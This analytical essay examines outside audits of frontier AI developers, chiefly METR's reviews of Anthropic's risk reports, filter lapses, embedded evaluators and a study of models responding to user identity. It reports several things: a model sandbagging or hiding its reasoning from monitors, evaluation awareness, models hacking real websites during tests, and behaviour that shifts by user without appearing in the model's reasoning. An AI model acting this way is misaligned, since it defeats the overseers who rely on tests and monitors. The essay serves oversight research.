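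METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Opus 4 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of bad intent. METR objected that the model could act on a bad motive without writing anything about it, at least on simple matters. It called this "instinctual" reasoning and thought Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. METR still considered it unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

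Some of Anthropic's supporting arguments were weaker. The company cited how easy it was to trick Opus 4 with malicious instructions as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans, but METR saw little connection. Anthropic also reasoned that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be incapable, because the company would then give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might want to wait and mislead researchers about how fast models were improving.

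Anthropic's published report was better than its drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic probably resolved more issues than the difference suggests. These corrections improved the report but make it harder to judge how reliable self-assessment is, because the public sees a document that an outsider has already helped to correct. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version, and recommended that people read the first.

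The next review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed a very low but not negligible risk, and METR again agreed after reading the unredacted report and other internal materials. METR's main concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass Anthropic's assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected more. It thought several subsidiary claims needed further analysis and experiments.

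METR would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's claim thus held up partly because of evidence that didn't exist when the company released the model. That evidence is also limited. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that such a tendency would cause a visible incident within weeks half the time. After a few weeks without a visible incident, the chance is still about 1%. If the model is good at hiding the tendency and would cause a visible incident only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 1.8%.

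### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR's May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI could take over research and development in any field, including AI, with catastrophic results. Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR, which also had non-public materials and some information from its previous review, concluded that the report didn't adequately support the rating.

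Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. Small samples can also miss a minority view entirely. For example, if 14% of a company's researchers thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time. A larger sample would fix that problem, but not another that METR raised, that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

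METR also pointed out that Anthropic had considered only full automation of AI research. AI could greatly speed up that research while people still did part of the work, and this might be dangerous too. Six months later, METR and Anthropic disagreed about this kind of acceleration.

On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field. METR had found what American financial auditing calls a deficiency, because Anthropic had signed off without sufficient evidence on a conclusion that seems to have been right. A company that reaches correct conclusions from poor evidence may not notice when they stop being correct.

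Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too. By then the company had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the rating nor METR's review covered.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a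 factor of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate, since the estimate of 1.97 is less than two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Besides the private report, METR had seen extensive internal data for a separate study of how fast the company's models were improving.

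The difference between slightly below and slightly above two matters because of the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from, say, faster growth in computing power.

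The company's statements changed quickly that autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Where | Statement about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Significant, but less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Amended filing for the sale of shares | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
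| 5 November | METR's separate study | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model probably doesn't meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last two statements from Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the previous day's system card, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

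Anthropic's reason also leaves its dispute with METR unresolved. The policy counts both expected and observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met without conceding that its July models had already met it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, read the published findings and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Those findings are less precise than "twice as fast" suggests. METR's main measure, a composite of many benchmark scores, had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: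 Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose Anthropic's models gained an average of 10 points a year in METR's baseline period, 12 a year in their fastest earlier stretch, and 19 a year now. They would be improving 1.9 times as fast by METR's comparison but only about 1.6 times as fast by the policy's. METR warned that the pace in its baseline period might have been unusually slow. So the July models could have been below the threshold even if METR's measurements are right.

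The threshold also measures something different from staff productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra explains how this could fit with a mere doubling of overall progress. Suppose that growth in computing power and improvements in methods each normally account for half of progress. If only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a simple economic model, then:

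improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, tripling the left side takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after accounting for the easiest ideas being found first. These assumptions are rough, but they show why asking staff how much faster they work is a poor way to test the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. Outsiders can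 therefore see that METR and Anthropic had reached similar conclusions by November, but they can't see much of the evidence that would show whether the August wording was a reasonable summary or a flattering one.

### The biological-weapons filters

The August report also contained an admission of a failure that METR's reviews had not been designed to find. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to read conversations with its models and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

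A software setting meant only for internal use gave about 50,000 people access without blocking, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off logging, so the exchanges never reached anyone who reviewed suspicious conversations. Outside vendors vetted the users, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

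After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

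That conclusion is plausible, but the check could have missed real misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would look like red-teaming, and the figures imply about 378 flagged transcripts of that kind. If 19 of them (5%) had been real attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have missed all 19 about one time in five. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful biology.

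The episode reflects fairly badly on self-assessment. Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were off, and rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and in August it raised the February rating to low. The failure was in something the report had not assessed, as may also have happened with PwC's assessments of Facebook. An engineer who tested the filters on Anthropic's public products might have found that they worked perfectly.

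Anthropic could have found the gap sooner by comparing the number of conversations on each platform with the number the filters had processed. PIP's certifier could similarly have compared the number of implants the company sold with the amount of approved silicone it bought. Such comparisons can show that something is missing, which is useful when a failure also stops the record-keeping that would normally reveal it.

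The same episode is also evidence in favour of self-reporting. METR's early reviews covered sabotage and its May review covered only automated research, so none would have covered the filters. Outsiders could hardly have found a fault in a private platform that left no logs. The public knows about the fault because Anthropic published the number of people affected, the cause and its mistaken rating. The company said it did so partly to encourage other developers to look for the same problem.

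Companies' admissions to the EPA were informative too, but those companies faced a regulator that could inspect and punish them. Anthropic was under less pressure to admit its failure, which speaks well of it, but there was also less to stop it from leaving things out. Disclosing a failure may also be easier after finding that it apparently did no harm, so one honest report of such a failure is limited evidence of what a company would do after a harmful one.

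In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported and was surprised that it chose to reveal them. But he doubted its confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model. In another case, Anthropic's tests had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the models hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a large review it began after the events at OpenAI.

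Anthropic similarly concluded that finding the filter gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An outside tip had already revealed one in April 2026, when a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models that weren't part of their work. They could reach Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

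### Standards that the company can change

A developer's claim that its models are below a danger threshold depends on where the threshold is. Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds before the August report. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Such a model seems close to the old threshold, and possibly over it.

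There can be good reasons for such a change. A threshold that almost any useful biology model would cross does little to identify dangerous ones. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario, though he worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He objects more strongly to revising thresholds when a model is about to cross them, because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. An outside auditor can check whether a model meets the current standard, but readers also need to know whether it would have met the previous one.

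In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its developers would reject) from very low to low. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the internal version of the report. Such a review can test the company's reasoning but can do little to test the facts behind it.

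One check on the August report came from a Claude model, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It opened by stating the obvious conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", partly because a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had repeatedly failed. Mythos 5 also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that it considered among the most informative about the model's alignment.

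Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't have time to rewrite the section to address them fully. The review was therefore more than a formality, but it can't replace an outside assessor, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose the question and decided what to publish. If the model had the kind of hidden misalignment that the section was about, its review would provide very little assurance. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports, but had not done so for the August report.

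### Other developers

Anthropic appears most often in this record because it has published more about its failures and opened more of its risk reports to outside review. The record can't be used to rank companies by honesty, because a detailed report gives reviewers more to criticise than a few general assurances do. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This might mean that other developers have had no such failures, haven't looked for them, or have kept quiet about them.

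Other companies have allowed some scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this.

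Outsiders can compare many more companies if they use only public documents. In 2023, for example, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models before release and protect them from theft. A grader can break such promises into specific actions and give a company a point for each one it has publicly shown it took. Graders can judge how complete a safety framework or system card is in the same way. This method is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and it gives companies a reason to publish.

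A score that counts only documented actions measures documentation as well as conduct. Suppose two developers each promise ten actions. The first takes eight but documents only four, while the second takes five and documents them all. The first scores 40% and the second 50%, although the first did more. A low score is good evidence that the public can't verify a company's promises, but weak evidence that the company broke them.

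A high score can also mislead. In February 2026, a grader would have seen that Anthropic had filters against biological weapons and a published risk report, and could reasonably have given it full marks for both. But by then the filters had been off for 50,000 contractors for about nine months. If the grader deducted a point after Anthropic disclosed this in August, Anthropic would have lost that point for being honest, while a rival that had the same gap but didn't disclose it would have kept its point.

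## On what terms outside evaluators work at AI companies

A grader who relies on a developer's public documents can't discover that a private platform is missing a filter. An outside evaluator working at the company might, but she needs the company's permission to look and often its agreement on what she can publish. Whether outsiders should believe her report depends partly on those terms.

The lack of agreed terms is an old problem. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations connected with algorithm audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found that audits were poorly defined and had no widely used standards, so outsiders could hardly verify a claim that a product had been audited. The New York auditors whom Groves and colleagues later interviewed also disagreed about what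 independence required.

For frontier models, the evidence comes mostly from contracts, disclosures and individual accounts. In an online discussion, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an employee of SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, wanted the US government to mandate testing before release, because without a mandate each developer decided whether to arrange it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not meant to claim that its early work audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Both organisations now evaluate Anthropic's models by agreement with the company. Their access has grown, but it still depends on the company's consent.

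### What different kinds of access allow

Most outside assessments of frontier AI still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators with more access can examine more of the things that might go wrong:

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test how the product responds to inputs of her choice | Models and settings that only the company's staff use |
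| Model internals | Study the model's parameters and internal activity | Faults in the surrounding software or the company's procedures |
| Documents and logs | Compare the company's claims with its records | Anything the company didn't record or hand over |
| Staff | Ask how procedures work in practice and where to look next | Anything staff don't know or won't discuss |
| Live internal systems | Test safeguards where the company's own AI agents work | Systems outside the agreed scope |

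Anthropic's missing biological filters show why an evaluator may need several kinds of access. To find the gap, an evaluator would probably have needed a list of every platform where people used the models, and an engineer who could explain how each one was connected to the filters. Testing the public products or studying the model would not have revealed it.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers access to people the most important kind of access. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his claim that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. This is an exaggeration now that AI models can search large archives. Mythos 5, for example, took 24 minutes to find omissions in Anthropic's draft risk report. But an evaluator who relies on an AI model to search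 must also judge whether it missed something, and staff can help with that.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

1. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
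2. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
3. AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
4. AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

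Suppose a developer claims that its filters check every conversation. An auditor at the lowest level might test the filters on each platform the developer lists. At the second level, she might compare the list with internal records and question the engineers. At the highest level, she would have to rule out the possibility that the developer had hidden a platform and altered the records to match.

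These levels would help readers avoid mistaking a narrow check for a guarantee about the whole company. PwC's assessment of Facebook would have been easier to interpret with a prominent statement that it depended on management's description of its own controls. But a high level doesn't guarantee honesty, since an auditor can see everything and still leave out what would upset the client.

To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make auditor shopping harder. They also propose a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits, though the proposals would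 also restrict those organisations.

### The case for working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that the usual tests miss a growing part of the risk. Developers use their most capable models in their own research, sometimes long before a release. The risk from this use depends on what the models can access inside the company and who monitors them. An evaluator can't learn either by sending prompts from outside.

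Working on site should also make an investigation more flexible. If a log contains an unexplained gap, an embedded evaluator can ask the engineer responsible and request the next file, whereas a remote evaluator may have to renegotiate the scope. Charnock and colleagues add that the company can keep its most sensitive systems in its own building. But evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work.

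Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but they have legal powers, while an outside evaluator works at an AI company by invitation.

The first two trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The evaluators couldn't query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

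The first trial is good evidence that an outsider with access can find problems that staff have missed. It provides little evidence about how honestly embedded evaluators report what they find, because nobody independently repeated the work. Also, the evaluator and the company mostly share an interest in finding vulnerabilities, since the company can fix them. Their interests are more likely to conflict when a finding would delay a profitable release.

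Charnock and colleagues recommend much stronger terms than those of the trials:

- Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.
- The assessment should be continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.
- Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company should publish its response.
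- The company should have only a narrow right to redact, and evaluators should say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
- Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government if those fail to act.

Continuous access would partly solve the problem of announced visits, which allowed the breast implant maker PIP to clear away its industrial silicone before inspectors came. A company would find it harder to keep up a false appearance for a year than for an afternoon. Evaluators' ability to report to a government also matters because, although a board can order changes, its members may have approved the decision that the evaluator is criticising.

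### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. The company says it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to examine this information on the public's behalf and report what it shows.

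Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR will publish its results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them.

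Anthropic can still require redactions. Amodei's September proposal allowed the company to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary information, but not to remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The first two categories are fairly narrow, but "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company hasn't published. Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as proprietary, and on whether the evaluator can tell readers about the decision.

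When METR assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

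Readers of that assessment know METR's conclusion and roughly how much of the argument they can't check, which is much better than a report with undisclosed cuts. Disclosing cuts also makes the absence of a warning informative, much as silence is in the theory of disclosure. For example, METR opened its report on four companies by stating that it knew of no important redactions beyond those it described. If evaluators always include such a statement, readers can be suspicious of a report without one.

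When METR discloses that it relied on a confidential chart, readers must still trust its reading of that chart. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have disagreed with it. As a kind of backcheck, a second evaluator with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making the chart public.

Companies may also redact the most important evidence most heavily. A method that makes research much faster is good evidence of acceleration, but rivals would also want to copy it. A company could describe a failed safety filter without giving competitors much of an advantage. Embedded evaluators are therefore likely to show more of their evidence about some risks than about others.

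### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic's Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still privately seeking significant control over publication. According to these sources, as summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

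Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves which methods to use, what to conclude and what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports but usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

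Anthropic's explanation for new firms is reasonable for factual errors, since a newcomer might misread an internal test and the company should be able to point that out. But the company needs only a chance to comment to correct errors, not a right of approval. The policy also gives the weakest publication rights to the evaluators with the least experience of the company, who may be the least able to resist pressure.

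According to Reuters, the companies' main worry is that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. This worry is plausible. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

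METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes internal rules against leaks, with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Such precautions address the risk of leaks without giving the AI company a say over the evaluator's conclusions.

Some of the other measures that Reuters describes could make assessments worse. One is for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which may make engineers less willing to admit problems in front of colleagues. Another is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but evaluators would have fewer chances to compare companies, and each would depend more on a single host.

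Evaluators can also concede too much to get companies to take part. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a company could withdraw without METR announcing it. METR sent the companies its draft, but those that stayed couldn't block it. The right to withdraw quietly may have been necessary to recruit them for a first attempt. If it became permanent, companies with bad results could withdraw without the public knowing, much like the New York employers who paid for audits and then declined to post them.

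### Models withheld from the UK institute

Even a government-backed evaluator can lose access to a company's models. Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review frontier models.

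On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without prior testing by the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold the models back until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said it was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared, so the US government has given the only explanation on record for the September releases.

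Anthropic let METR test Opus 5.5 before release, according to METR's *Updates*, so the model wasn't too secret to show any outsider. If Politico's account is right, the institute missed out for political reasons, and the companies may have had little choice. An assessor with no legal right to a model can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

### Whether METR is independent enough

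METR, a non-profit funded by donations, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in the client-pays model by accepting no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies.

METR could still have a reason to be lenient, because it needs access to do its work and Anthropic can choose another evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Funding from donations doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient, since donors presumably support METR because it can see things that others can't.

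So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. It found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it six places inside the company. This is encouraging, but it is only one company, and one that wanted to be seen as open. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a major model would be a harder test.

Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the companies they evaluate. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reports that Anthropic is paying Faculty and that the company admits this is not how it should work. Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It will have trouble meeting this standard until somebody else chooses or pays the evaluators.

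Auditors may find social ties to AI companies harder to avoid than financial ones. Chiodo imagines auditors who have a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

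Evidence from other fields supports this concern. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when they returned to the same site, and the agents in the laboratory experiments favored their clients without noticing. METR's published criticisms suggest that its staff can disagree with people they know. But METR made most of them before its team moved into Anthropic's offices, so they aren't evidence of how a year of working alongside Anthropic's staff will affect the team's judgment.

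METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers but doesn't make an evaluator less biased. Rotating the individual evaluators would probably help more, as would having someone who has never met the company's staff review each draft. Keeping evaluators away from the company altogether would avoid the friendships, but it would also remove the access that made the March findings possible.

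### Too few people and no settled tests

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. This may be too strict, since an inspector doesn't have to be able to build a reactor to notice a missing safety check. But qualified evaluators are in short supply. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff besides its leadership. Placing six evaluators at each of the four companies in its pilot would take 24 people if each evaluator could work at only one company at a time.

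Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It lists eight assessments of particular companies or their models between March and early November, six of them at Anthropic. Because so much of its work is at one company, METR has a lot to lose if the relationship ends, and other developers get less scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or subcontract work, which would spread scarce expertise more widely.

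Hiring more staff wouldn't settle what outside evaluators should test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test could mean that the model is safe or that training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

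Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. The need for public evidence is a serious difficulty for embedded evaluation, where the public has to accept conclusions drawn from evidence it can't see. Financial auditors can keep a client's records confidential because their profession has largely agreed on how to interpret them. AI evaluators haven't reached that agreement, so a confidential assessment depends much more on their personal judgement. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing the methods and negative results, even where they redact training details.

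### Models that respond to who is asking

Even an evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest would face another difficulty, which is that models may behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested for this in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study from the non-profit laboratory Transluce published in August 2026.

The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. For each identity, the researchers provided the user's name, email address and professional background. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

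The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The differences were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points. Claude was suspicious of Askell's borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often than of an ordinary user's. It was suspicious of Emily Bender's 14 points more often than of an ordinary user's.

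Two honest assessors could therefore get different results because of their names. If Askell and Bender each sent the same 1,000 borderline requests, these figures imply that Claude would be suspicious of about 213 more of Bender's. Askell and Bender are extreme cases from a list of 280, and most pairs would differ much less. But Ryan Greenblatt, whose name had one of the two largest overall effects, is on the list of technical staff at METR, which evaluates AI models.

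The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. But the names with the largest effects vary by model. When the researchers repeated the full test on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first and Askell 45th.

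Evaluators can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that its behaviour changes with the user's identity. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. Some older models mentioned it often, but the latest Claude and GPT models almost never did, though their behaviour changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, mentioning it in 63% of its reasoning.

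Zhong and colleagues' results show that a test with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that appears only with real people. Nobody yet knows why particular names matter. The researchers found no obvious harm in the situations they tested, and their results don't show that models deliberately deceive evaluators.

An evaluator can partly check for this by running the same test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and reporting any differences. But a model might still recognise her from her writing style or files on her computer. Chiodo would prefer to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples of ordinary use don't help researchers anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both samples of ordinary use, which show how a model behaves with real customers,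 and deliberate tests, which can explore dangerous situations that customers haven't yet created.

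## How current AI audit rules compare with the evidence

METR works inside Anthropic on terms that the two negotiated, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. A law could guarantee such terms. The EU AI Act sets rules for assessing AI products sold in Europe, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. In September 2026, six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. These rules give very different answers to the questions that mattered in older auditing industries:

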